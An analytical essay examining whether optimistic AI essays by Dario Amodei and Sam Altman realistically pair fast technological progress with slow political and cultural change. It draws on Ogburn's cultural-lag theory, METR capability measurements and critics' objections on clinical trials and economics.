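# Fast technology and slow politics and culture in optimistic AI essays

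## What the split is and how to test it

Since 2024, the chief executives of two leading AI companies have published essays about what advanced AI could do for people if its development goes well. Both forecast very rapid scientific progress. They also describe a good deal of ordinary life, which changes much less in their accounts than science does.

For example, *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, predicts that AI will fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He guesses that the results will include an end to most cancer and a human lifespan of about 150 years. The political consequence he picks is a radical improvement in the finances of Social Security and Medicare, the American pension and health programmes for older people.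 His prediction still has both programmes, and retirement, in place.

In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI head Sam Altman considers the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month. He also expects parts of daily life to stay the same in the 2030s, when people will still love their families, play games and "swim in lakes".

The split is a depiction in which technology speeds up greatly while politics, law, culture and family life keep changing at their usual pace. Governments still change hands, and customs still drift. The split is a property of a piece of writing, so finding it in an essay does not establish what the 2030s will be like.

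### Four things that can move at different speeds

"Technology" and "society" are too coarse as categories for judging a picture of fast technology and slow politics and culture. At least four things can change independently, and an imaginary drug that slows ageing shows where they diverge.

Capability is what the best AI systems can do under good conditions, such as designing a life-extending drug that works in mice. Adoption is how many people and firms use the technology, and for how much of what they do. For the drug, that means patients taking it, which depends on price, doctors and trust. Institutions are law, elections, courts and agencies. A regulator has to approve the drug, and a legislature eventually has to decide whether people who live to 150 can still draw a pension at 67. Culture is family, belief and custom, and here the drug raises stranger questions, such as what a 100-year-old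 daughter owes her 130-year-old mother.

AI capability can jump with a single model release. Institutions follow written schedules, such as terms of office and notice periods. Much of culture changes only as one generation replaces another, with no set schedule.

The four also do not always rank in the same order of speed. Amodei points out that mobile phones spread quickly in sub-Saharan Africa through the market, with no need for philanthropy. He contrasts such consumer technologies with nuclear power, which works well technically but has been held back by collective political decisions. So adoption can move much faster than institutions, but institutions can also stop it almost completely.

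Arguments about AI and society often treat evidence about one of these as evidence about another. Some people show that models are improving fast (capability) and conclude that the economy will transform (adoption). Others show that firms are slow to use the models (adoption) and conclude that politics will stay calm, which is a claim about institutions and needs its own evidence. Writers on technology law use the term "pacing problem" for the narrower gap between technology and the laws and regulators meant to govern it.

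### Ogburn's cultural lag

The older form of the idea dates from 1922, when the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that the parts of modern culture change at different rates and that, because they depend on one another, a quick change in one leaves others badly fitted to it. He separated material culture (houses, factories, machines, goods) from the laws, customs and beliefs through which people adapt to it. Material culture usually changes first, and the delay before the rest adjusts is called cultural lag. The Society for the History of Technology, in *William Fielding Ogburn*, describes this lag as a period of disequilibrium. In Ogburn's scheme, most of what people call social problems are symptoms of it.

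Ogburn's most careful example concerns industrial accidents. When tools were simple, accidents at work were few, and an injured worker could sue under the ordinary law of negligence. Ogburn thought this arrangement tolerable for its time. Railways and powered machinery then made accidents much more common, while judges developed defences that protected employers. An employer could argue that the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job, had been careless, or had been hurt through a fellow worker's fault. Workmen's compensation eventually replaced this system with payments based on the injury, without a lawsuit. Ogburn thought the United States needed such laws by some point between 1850 and 1870, but most industrial states got them only around 1915, a lag of about half a century. By projecting a later accident rate backwards, he estimated that about 300,000 men died in industrial work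 between 1870 and 1910.

Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884, so ignorance does not explain the delay. Ogburn gives other explanations. Most state legislatures met only every two years. One class needed the law, but the whole society had to pass it. People also come to regard the customary way of doing things as right, and so resist changing it. The delay lasted fifty years, but then the laws spread quickly. Five of the 48 states had compensation acts in force at the start of 1912, and 42 had them by the end of 1921.

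Ogburn's picture is much less comfortable than the split. As the machines improve, his slow domains work badly and people get hurt, and then the slow domains change too, often a great deal. For the family, *Social Change*, a 1924 review of Ogburn's book, lists compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labour laws among the adjustments that followed once industry had unsettled the farm household. Ogburn did allow that some of what families do, above all providing affection, has little to do with machinery. A forecast that people will go on loving their families can therefore be right about affection and still miss nearly everything else that happens to the household.

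The theory's weak point is dating the start of a lag. Ogburn had no early accident statistics, so he inferred the date from the growth of coal and iron output, railways, cities and the industrial workforce. Even with perfect statistics, he would have had to judge when the law *should* have changed. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a later study of the concept, reports that critics faulted the concept for this subjectivity, and argues that it survived because it let social scientists take sides on social issues while appearing impartial. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to claims that the law is "behind" AI, because they assume a view of where the law ought to be.

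### How fast AI capability is moving in late 2026

Two current measures of how fast AI is improving come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. The first is the time horizon, the length of task, counted in the time a human needs for it, that a model completes half the time. METR's older estimate was that this length doubled every seven months, or grew roughly threefold a year. By early 2026 it was growing about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the figures METR published at that time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The second measure is a composite of benchmark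 scores for Anthropic's models, which METR examined for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express quotes the result in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Since October 2025 the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

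There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but defends the redactions as a way to avoid showing other developers how to go faster (statement reprinted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). A steady doubling time for the time horizon also need not mean steady progress in the difficulty of the tasks models can do. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a human 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 are almost equally hard for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

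The kind of task matters too. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI to argue that models can handle only much shorter real research tasks than benchmarks suggest. He also argues that the length of task models could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. Part of this disagreement is probably about what to measure. Benchmarks test capability under tidy conditions, while Naam's data come from messy work inside firms and so partly reflect adoption. He still calls the capabilities impressive. Nobody in this dispute thinks AI is standing still, and there are at least measurements of the fast half of the split to debate.

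### Four readings of the same picture

What is an author doing who writes a split? There are four possibilities, and they call for different responses.

The author may be predicting, with reasons, that science will advance quickly while political institutions such as parliaments and customs such as weddings will not change as fast. Readers can act on such a claim. For example, a ministry that believed the prediction could keep its normal timetable for legislation.

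A deliberate limit of scope is different, though it can look identical on the page. An economist may work out the effect of a tax while holding everything else fixed, without believing that everything else will stay fixed. Amodei sets some limits like this openly. He picks five areas from a longer list of possible benefits, and he says he intentionally left out mind uploading (copying a person's brain into software). This is a respectable way to write, but a limit of scope gives no information about what lies outside it. If an essay leaves out elections for this reason, the omission gives readers no grounds to expect that elections will stay normal.

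An author may also choose a familiar setting to persuade, since it makes a strange claim easier to accept. Amodei says he wants to avoid a "sci-fi" tone because it leads people to take the claims less seriously. A persuasive motive weakens the picture as evidence without making it false, since an author who needs familiar surroundings to persuade readers would include them whether or not he expected them.

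Last, the split may be an unexamined default. The author thinks hard about one change and fills in the rest of the scene with the present day because it is readily available. This reading is the hardest to establish, since the only evidence for it is that the essay gives no reasons for the split, states no limit on its scope, and shows no concern with how readers will react. An author may have had reasons that he didn't write down, so this reading should be a last resort.

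One essay can contain all of these. An author might predict the pace of clinical trials, leave out elections on purpose, and choose scenes of home life for their charm, so each passage has to be sorted separately. The sorting also has to allow for change, because the same split can be treated as a forecast while readers admire it and as only a sketch once somebody objects.

### Four tests of a real prediction

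Of the four, only a prediction can turn out to be wrong about how fast society changes. These are the things to look for before treating a split as a prediction.

1. *A mechanism for each slow domain.* "Politics is slow" only restates the claim. A fixed four-year term of office is a mechanism, and so is a legislature that meets every second year. The mechanism also has to belong to the domain in question: fixed election dates do nothing to explain why marriage or religion should stay as they are.
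2. *A rate.* If biology moves ten times faster than usual, one American presidential term holds forty years' worth of it, and an author who expects normal politics should be able to say roughly what Congress gets done in that term. "The usual pace" is too loose. Workmen's compensation took half a century counting from the need for it, and about a decade counting from the first state laws that lasted. With a fifty-year lag, the law would catch up with the first discoveries of a ten-year compressed century some forty years after it had ended.
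3. *An answer to the feedback objection.* Fast and slow domains affect each other. Slow institutions can hold technology back, as when a drug waits for its trial, and then the technology is not so fast after all. Or technology can push institutions and habits along, as steam power did when it moved work out of the home and filled the cities, and then they are not so slow. Either way the gap narrows. The author has to explain why the influence is weak, or why it takes longer to arrive than the period he is describing. The second answer is a serious one, since Ogburn's whole theory is that connected parts of a culture can stay out of step for decades.
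4. *Something that would count against it.* This could be a major law that goes from draft to enforcement in weeks, or a sharp change in when people marry or stop working within a few years of the technology's arrival. An author who would shrug at any such event, and equally at its absence, has not predicted anything.

Ogburn's own theory shows that this standard can largely be met. He names mechanisms, gives a rate for the case he studied most closely, and includes feedback from the start. He does only moderately well at saying what would count against him. He says anyone claiming a lag must show that the old rule fitted the old conditions better than it fits the new ones, and he tries to show this for workmen's compensation. But he concedes that the answer often comes down to argument and opinion for several of his other examples, including elected legislatures and foreign policy.

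## Machines of Loving Grace, 2024: a century of biology in a decade

Ogburn arrived at his half-century lag by working through one case in detail. Amodei does something similar for biology in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024. He describes the kind of AI he has in mind and what would still slow it down, and uses this to estimate how much progress in biology could fit into a decade. For politics and the economy, he offers hopes and some ideas, but no comparable estimate.

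### Powerful AI and the things that limit it

The whole forecast depends on what Amodei calls powerful AI, a term he prefers to "artificial general intelligence". The 5 to 10 years the forecast covers begin only once powerful AI exists, which he thought could happen as early as 2026 or much later.

Amodei defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can do anything a person can do from a computer, such as ordering materials or giving instructions to staff. It works alone on tasks for days or weeks and asks for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or in teams. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter"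 and repeats the definition in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

Amodei rejects two extreme views of how fast powerful AI could change the world. The first is that smarter systems would keep building smarter ones and transform the world within days. He objects that building hardware and running experiments take time. The second is that data and social obstacles already limit progress so tightly that more intelligence would add very little. He finds this equally implausible, because he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve faster.

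To find a position in between, he borrows an idea from economics. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from adding a little more of it while everything else stays fixed. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei wants to ask the same question about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with this task, and over what period? When the answer is "not much", something else is the bottleneck, meaning a step that does not speed up and so limits the whole process. He lists five candidates:

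- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
- *The need for data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- *Intrinsic complexity.* In a chaotic system small errors grow so quickly that even an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
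- *Constraints from humans.* These include legal requirements on clinical trials, people's willingness to change their habits, and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back supersonic flight and even elevators.
- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

Most of these limits weaken over time. AI might invent a laboratory method that replaces an animal experiment, or help create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. Amodei therefore expects the limits to severely restrict what AI can do at first, and AI to find ways around most of them later.

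In this framework, politics and custom fall under constraints from humans. That category includes things as different as a law on drug trials, a patient's distrust of a vaccine and a government's foreign policy, and each would need its own estimate of how long a delay it causes. Amodei comes closest to giving such an estimate for drug trials and for the delivery of medicines to poor countries.

### From one major discovery a year to ten

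Amodei has in mind a virtual biologist that designs experiments and runs them, either through robots or by telling people what to do, as the head of a laboratory does with graduate students. He says this is different from the tool for analysing data that many biologists imagine when they doubt AI can do much with bad data.

Amodei bases his estimate on biology's major discoveries, which come perhaps once a year and together arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools or techniques, such as CRISPR gene editing, new kinds of microscope, genome sequencing, and therapies that reprogram a patient's immune cells. He claims that having many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more.

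Amodei's evidence is historical. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many came years later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn it into a general gene editor. Successful projects often began as neglected side projects with little money. Amodei also thinks that most discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

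Amodei infers 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years from a tenfold rate of discovery. He applies the full tenfold speedup to all progress because he thinks everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the major discoveries. If major discoveries account for half of progress and speed up tenfold, while the other half continues at its current pace, the overall rate rises only 5.5 times, and a decade brings 55 years of progress. The rest may follow in the long run, but it depends on routine experiments and trials in patients, which are the slow parts.

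He also explains why he doesn't expect a hundredfold speedup. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments have a minimum duration. A project that needs four successive three-month rounds of mouse experiments takes a year, however skilled the experimenter is. A thousand such projects run in parallel also take a year, but they produce a thousand results. So Amodei is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year but open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10, although both average at least a hundredfold speedup. His argument rules out a very short schedule much more firmly than a very high rate of progress.

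In *Levers for Biological Progress*, Niko McCarty agrees with the aim but doubts that biologists could make full use of a superintelligence today. Almost every experiment in molecular biology requires copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, which takes up to a week. Human cells divide only about once a day. If someone moves a plant gene into the bacterium *E. coli*, nobody can reliably predict whether the bacterium will make a working protein. McCarty also repeats a story from Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse. Rodriques's laboratory spent six months discovering that a chemical leaching from a rubber gasket was spoiling an experiment. To find the cause, a robot would have had to notice an oily film without being told to look for it.

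Amodei can answer that these are his own limiting factors and that intelligence will find ways around them. McCarty suggests some, such as replacing *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes at best, with a marsh bacterium that doubles in 9.4 minutes. He thinks people could remove the bottlenecks without AI, but probably faster with it. The length of the slow early phase remains in dispute. Amodei gives no figure, and three or four slow years would use up much of the 5-to-10-year window.

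Thomas Wolf's *The Einstein AI model* questions whether AI will make such discoveries. Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, accepts that one or two breakthroughs a year account for most scientific progress, and like Amodei he uses CRISPR as an example. But he thinks CRISPR shows that breakthroughs come from people who question what everyone else takes for granted, while AI models resemble excellent students who answer other people's questions. He expects "a country of yes-men on servers", and Fortune (2025) reported him making the same case a few months later. Wolf was judging the models of early 2025, so newer ones could prove him wrong. Amodei could also reply that a system that cannot make original discoveries doesn't meet his definition of powerful AI. That would protect his forecast, but Wolf's doubt would then apply to whether and when powerful AI arrives, a question Amodei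 deliberately sets aside.

The historical record is also awkward for Amodei. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* describes the work of Jack Scannell, who showed that drug discovery kept getting more expensive through the rise of biotechnology, the Human Genome Project and the first AI-designed drugs. ("Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after the law about computers getting cheaper.) Amodei would say that these gave human researchers better tools, whereas he is talking about AI doing most of the work itself. The distinction is fair, but it means the record so far offers him little direct support.

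### Can a drug trial take one year?

Amodei accepts that bureaucracy slows human trials of new drugs, but he blames much of the delay on the drugs' small effects. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell its benefit from chance. As a rule of thumb, a drug with half the effect needs four times as many patients. A drug that works very well needs far fewer, and regulators already have a faster track for it. The mRNA COVID vaccines won approval in 9 months, and Amodei thinks about 2 should have been enough. He concludes that his forecast is compatible with a delay of about a year per drug, with many drugs in testing at once and a few attempts at each.

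A successful drug currently takes 10.5 years on average to go from the first human trial to approval, according to ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024). That follows five or six years of laboratory and animal work. A decade is therefore too short for even one attempt, though it would have room for several if each trial took one year. So the compressed 21st century depends on a roughly tenfold cut in trial times as much as on a tenfold rise in discoveries.

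Amodei suggested the one-year figure again in a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which prompted Ruxandra Teslo to reply in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. She argues that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier to progress. In a passage that Marginal Revolution (2026) reprinted, she points out that chronic diseases develop over years or decades, with ageing the extreme case, so the outcomes that matter, such as organ failure or death, take just as long to observe.

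The best objection to Amodei's treatment of trials is that some diseases develop slowly. His point about strong drugs doesn't answer this, because a large effect reduces the number of patients a trial needs more than it reduces the wait. COVID was a favourable case because people caught it within weeks, so the vaccine trials soon had enough infections to compare. But if a disease takes 15 years to disable someone, a one-year trial cannot show that even a perfect drug prevents the disability, since the untreated patients wouldn't be disabled yet either.

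Amodei's 2024 essay offers a partial way around long studies of ageing. He wants biomarkers, measurable signs in the body that stand in for the eventual outcome, good enough that a drug cannot improve the sign without improving health. He also hopes for better animal models and simulations. But someone must first show that a biomarker predicts how long people live, and unless existing medical records can settle that, it takes the kind of long study the biomarker was meant to replace. Amodei concedes in a footnote that people may not know within the essay's 5 to 10 years whether lifespans have doubled.

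Others who follow the industry also think the main obstacle comes after drug discovery. In *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma*, Billy Perrigo (2026) calls trials the real bottleneck and reports on a company that uses AI to speed them up. *AI After Drug Development*, an interview with Abhishaike Mahajan of the cancer start-up Noetik, has the same premise. The news site Transformer warns against reading current successes as proof of a faster process. A new cancer vaccine that some people in the technology industry credit to AI entered its first human trial in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed and after years of laboratory work.

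Regulators would have to speed up a great deal too. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has begun to issue guidance on AI in drug development, and urges it to move much faster. Under the centre's proposal, the agency would accept validated models or smaller studies wherever they can settle the question, and require a randomised human trial only where nothing else can. Amodei's forecast depends on a change of this kind, because the medicines would arrive late if the agency kept its usual pace.

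### What he expects in each of the five areas

Amodei sets out to say how fast things will happen, and in what order, in each of the five areas he covers. His answers get vaguer as he moves from laboratory science to society.

| Area | Speed | What he expects | His confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and health | 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 | Cancer deaths and cases down by 95% or more; most genetic disease prevented or cured | His "basic prediction"; details will be wrong |
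| Neuroscience and mental health | The same | Cures or very effective treatment for most mental illness | A guess, made for the same reasons as for biology; "very uncertain" about conditions rooted in brain structure |
| Economic development and poverty | 5 to 10 years | Perhaps 50% of AI-driven health benefits reach the poorest countries; 20% annual growth in the developing world as a "dream scenario" | Optimistic about health; "hopeful, though not confident" about growth |
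| Peace and governance | No figure; a "long and protracted" fight | Democracies lead the world and improve at home | Success "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely" |
| Work and meaning | No figure; "short term" and "long run" | Jobs continue for a while, then the economy needs a new organisation | No clear answers |

Amodei's 20% annual growth rate for poor countries combines 10% from AI-assisted economic policy, a rate that matches the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the late 20th century, and 10% from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. Starting from his figure of about $2,000 per person and ignoring population growth, 20% a year gives roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Only the ten-year figure is close to China's level. Amodei does call this scenario a goal that people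 would have to work for, and Ralph Losey, a lawyer who admires the essay, notes in *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'* that Amodei describes this whole group of items as guesses.

The 50% for health benefits is also a guess, but it has better precedents, since international campaigns have eradicated smallpox and nearly eradicated polio. Other good inventions have spread less evenly. McCarty describes a rice variety that survives up to two weeks of flooding, while ordinary rice dies after about three days. When its seeds were first distributed in South Asia, many farmers could not get any because other farmers refused to sell to or trade with members of certain castes, a problem that better plant science would not have solved.

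### Political change without a timetable

*Machines of Loving Grace* only partly fits the split between fast technology and slow politics, because Amodei wants politics to change a great deal. He sees no strong reason to think AI inherently favours democracy, and he worries that it will improve propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposes an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies secures the supply of chips, keeps them from its adversaries and builds powerful AI quickly. The coalition would use the resulting military superiority as a stick and a share in AI's benefits as a carrot. At best, he writes, this leads to an "eternal 1991", with democracies as dominant as they were when the Soviet Union collapsed. Within countries, he imagines AI that helps judges to be impartial, helps citizens find common ground, and gets people every public service they are entitled to. In his closing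 pages he writes of a renaissance of liberal democracy.

Amodei does suggest how some of this might happen. He argues that healthier and better-educated people tend to give less support to authoritarian leaders. He also argues that dictators survive partly because citizens don't know how many others oppose the regime, and that AI that censors cannot block could change that. But he never says how many countries these effects would reach or by when, and he calls his proposals for improving democracies "somewhat vague". Although he forecasts unprecedented advances in medicine, his political goal is oddly familiar, a permanent and improved version of the order people already knew in 1991.

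Critics doubt that other countries would respond as the entente plan requires. The physicist Max Tegmark calls the plan fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's own security interests. In a collection of reactions in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, *AI #86*, Haydn Belfield argued that rival governments facing permanent inferiority might answer with cyberattacks or blockades instead of giving up. T. Greer noted that in much of the world liberal democrats cannot win free elections, so spreading accurate information would not necessarily bring them to power. Amodei never promised success, which makes this part of the essay a plan rather than a prediction.

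He is more definite about the direction of economic change. He expects people to keep their jobs at first, through comparative advantage. If AI does 90% of a job, the people who do the remaining 10% become much more productive, and their part of the work grows. Even an AI that is better at everything may cost too much to use for some tasks. In the long run, though, he thinks AI will be so capable and cheap that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". Its replacement might include a universal basic income, or AI systems might run the economy and distribute resources to people.

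Amodei finds it reassuring that civilisation has already moved from hunting to farming and from feudalism to industry. These changes show that societies can reorganise themselves, but they took generations at least, so they are no evidence that societies can do it on the schedule he gives for biology. He also never says how long the "short term" lasts.

### Twenty years of biology per Congress

At ten times the usual rate, biology would advance 20 years during one two-year US Congress, with about 20 major discoveries instead of two. The 20 years before the essay, 2004 to 2024, brought the first control of nerve cells with light, CRISPR gene editing, the first approved therapies with reprogrammed immune cells, and the mRNA vaccines. A member of the House would see comparable progress in a single term, and the compressed century would take five Congresses.

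The advances Amodei lists would require those members to decide who pays for the new treatments and whether parents may screen embryos for mental illness, which he expects to be controversial. He predicts that citizens of rich countries will demand access and that their governments are able to organise it, but he doesn't say how a legislature would deal with two decades' worth of such questions in one two-year term.

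How hard it would be for Congress to keep up depends on how long drug trials take. If they take a year, Congress faces 20 years of new medicine per two-year term. If they still take 10.5 years, a discovery made during the first Congress of the decade reaches patients in about the sixth, after the decade is over. Congress could then keep its normal pace, but most of the century's worth of progress would still be in laboratories when the decade ended.

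Critics of the forecast expect a smaller gap between technological and social change, for different reasons. In reactions that Mowshowitz reprinted, the economist Tyler Cowen said he sees human failings and legal and institutional limits as more binding than Amodei does, and so expects slower progress. Mowshowitz thinks biology could advance even faster than Amodei predicts, but he objects to what he reads as an exercise that holds the background stable. He says he would be very surprised if the world had powerful AI for five years or more while the economy stayed normal and the AI got no better. Amodei addresses part of this in a footnote, where he expects AI to help build better AI but thinks his limiting factors will weaken the effect on everything else.

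Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* disputes the essay's order of events. Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, attributes only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988 to research and development. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform, it judged that abstract reasoning alone would suffice for six, and for only one of the five most important. Epoch argues that by the time AI can replace researchers, it will already have replaced many other workers, and public opinion about AI will have shifted profoundly. On this view, mass automation would change the country before the century of biology arrived.

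Epoch sorted tasks by its staff's guesses, and Amodei has a good reply to the result. His AI can speed up research by directing human technicians, without doing the physical work itself. But this reply doesn't address the rest of the economy. By definition, powerful AI can do any job that a person does from a computer, so it could take over accounting as readily as the planning of experiments. Amodei's point about comparative advantage is a reason to expect people to keep some kind of work, but not to expect calm politics while millions of them change what they do.

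### How the essay does on the four tests

Amodei explains well why biology can speed up and why it cannot become instantaneous. He also explains why clinical trials and, in the short term, employment would change slowly. He doesn't explain why elections, legislatures or family life would, but for the most part he doesn't claim that they will stay as they are.

"Machines of Loving Grace" gives a rate of progress for biology and neuroscience and a rough one for the spread of medicines to poor countries, but none for politics or the economic order. Amodei derived "a century in a decade" for laboratory research, and quoting it as a forecast for society as a whole applies it too broadly.

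"Machines of Loving Grace" includes more feedback between technology and society than its critics sometimes allow. In the essay, slow trials hold back medicine, better health helps democracy, and people who refuse AI may fall further behind because they also refuse its help with their decisions. But it doesn't give the timing of these effects. If better health strengthens democracy within five years, politics is not slow, and if it takes fifty, the democratic renaissance falls well outside the period the essay covers.

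Amodei's health predictions are specific enough to be proved wrong. If cancer deaths had fallen by only a third ten years after powerful AI arrived, he would have been wrong. But it would be hard to agree on when the ten years began, because a forecaster whose prediction failed can always say that the AI was not yet powerful enough. Amodei names no result in governance that would surprise him. Matthew Barnett, another of the critics Mowshowitz quotes, objected to a footnote in which Amodei says that a tame pace is good for society. Barnett argued that if some of the statements describe what Amodei would like rather than what he expects, it is misleading to call them predictions.

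Most of the essay can be sorted on this basis. In the biology section Amodei makes a prediction and gives reasons for it, while in the governance section he sets out hopes and a strategy for achieving them. He deliberately limits the passage on Social Security and Medicare to the effects of biology, and ends it by remarking how much the world will change "even if biology is the only area" that AI speeds up. The survival of both programmes in that passage therefore doesn't show that he expects American politics to stay the same.

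## Altman and OpenAI on daily life, 2024 to 2025

Altman says in three blog posts that the changes AI brings will be gradual for ordinary people, and OpenAI says the same in a company statement. All four appeared within fourteen months. Altman doesn't estimate how long a drug trial or a cell culture takes. Amodei, by contrast, worked out what would slow biology down but wrote rather little about how people would live through the speedup.

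In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), Altman writes mostly about work. He expects AI to change labour markets significantly, but thinks most jobs will change "more slowly than most people think". OpenAI reused a phrase from this post, "it won't happen all at once", in *Introducing the Intelligence Age*, which explained its Super Bowl advertisement. In *Three Observations*, posted in February 2025, Altman adds that people will still "fall in love, create families, get in fights online, hike in nature". *The Gentle Singularity*, posted in June, makes a similar point and mentions families and lakes. OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) in November without naming an author.

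| Text | What speeds up | What stays or changes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| *The Intelligence Age*, September 2024 | Superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) possibly in "a few thousand days"; eventually a repaired climate, a space colony and all of physics | Most jobs |
| *Three Observations*, February 2025 | The price of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year; by 2035 anyone can command as much intellect as everyone had in 2025 | How people spend their time in the short run |
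| *The Gentle Singularity*, June 2025 | Perhaps a decade of research in a year, or a month | Love, play and creativity in the 2030s; the social contract, which changes over "a few decades" |
| *AI progress and recommendations*, November 2025 | The price falls 40-fold a year; very small discoveries in 2026, more significant ones from 2028 | Day-to-day life, which will feel "surprisingly constant" |

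In June 2025, Altman wrote about daily life staying much the same over a far longer period than he had in February. In February he said only that people would spend 2025 mostly as they had spent 2024, a modest claim that would be true of most consecutive years. Four months later he was writing about the whole of the 2030s. He also dropped fighting online from his list of activities, leaving only things people did before they had electricity.

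Altman's speeds are hard to pin down. A decade of research in a year would be a 10-fold speedup, which matches Amodei's figure for biology. A decade in a month would be 120-fold, more than the 100-fold speedup (a century in a year) that Amodei doubts biology could manage. The two don't directly contradict each other, because Altman's sentence begins with "if" and comes in a passage about AI research, which doesn't have to wait for lab animals to grow. Still, a forecast of calm daily life depends heavily on whether the speedup is 10-fold or 120-fold.

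Altman and OpenAI also conflate three claims: that some things about people will not change, that fast change will feel manageable, and that institutions will change gradually. Any of these can be true without the others. During the French Revolution, for example, people still loved their families, but institutions changed very fast and many people did not find the change manageable.

### Families, games and lakes

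Altman's claim about families, games and lakes is almost certainly true. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that it would have been true at any other time as well. He points out that people did all of these things in 1000 BCE, and plausibly in 100,000 BCE. If their lives count as "not wildly different" from ours, then Altman has predicted little more than human survival into the 2030s.

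The best reply is that it is unfair to quote Altman's line about lakes without the sentence that follows, where he says that in other very important ways the 2030s will likely be "wildly different from any time that has come before". Later he also imagines people solving high-energy physics one year and starting to colonise space the next, so he isn't describing a decade of normal life.

But this reply saves Altman's claim by giving up the split between fast technology and slow politics and culture. People have swum in lakes under both kings and presidents, so they could still do so in a wildly different world.

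Altman also expects many people to choose to live in much the same way as they do now, while some decide to "plug in" to brain-computer interfaces. Mowshowitz asks whether refusing would be like refusing to own a phone or a computer, if those devices could also take your job. People can only choose to keep an old way of life if they can afford it, which depends on wages, prices and law rather than on love of family.

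OpenAI's November version is better because it is riskier. Day-to-day life includes commuting, paid work and childcare, all of which could change within a few years. OpenAI expects daily life to stay constant because, it says, "the way we live has a lot of inertia even with much better tools".

### Would it feel manageable?

Altman thinks living through rapid progress in AI will probably feel "impressive but manageable", mainly because people get used to things, so that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". People who are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph soon wonder when it will write a novel.

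OpenAI offers the Turing test as evidence. A machine passes this test if people exchanging text with it can't tell it from a human. Researchers had talked about the test for decades, but OpenAI writes that when AI passed it, daily life "just kept going".

There are two possible explanations for that calm. People may have gotten used to AI, or most of them may have barely used what it can do. OpenAI points to the second in the same statement, where it calls the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it "immense". Passing the test was a gain in capability, not in adoption. If people got used to AI, life may stay calm as it improves, but if most were barely using what they had, the calm could end when they catch up.

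Mowshowitz takes the second view. He says he hasn't had time to work out everything the newest models could do for him, and that people cope with AI mostly by ignoring it. He thinks this is also why there have been so few AI-driven scams, deepfakes and cyberattacks, and so few giant productivity boosts.

Altman's second argument is that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but is one smooth curve. This is correct, because a quantity that doubles at fixed intervals grows by the same factor in every ten-year stretch, so the curve looks the same from any point. But that holds whether the doubling takes ten years or ten days, so the shape can't show that the change is manageable. Whether it is depends on how much changes in the time it takes to learn a trade or pass a law. And if research sped up tenfold, the doubling time itself would shrink,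 and the curve would no longer look the same from every point.

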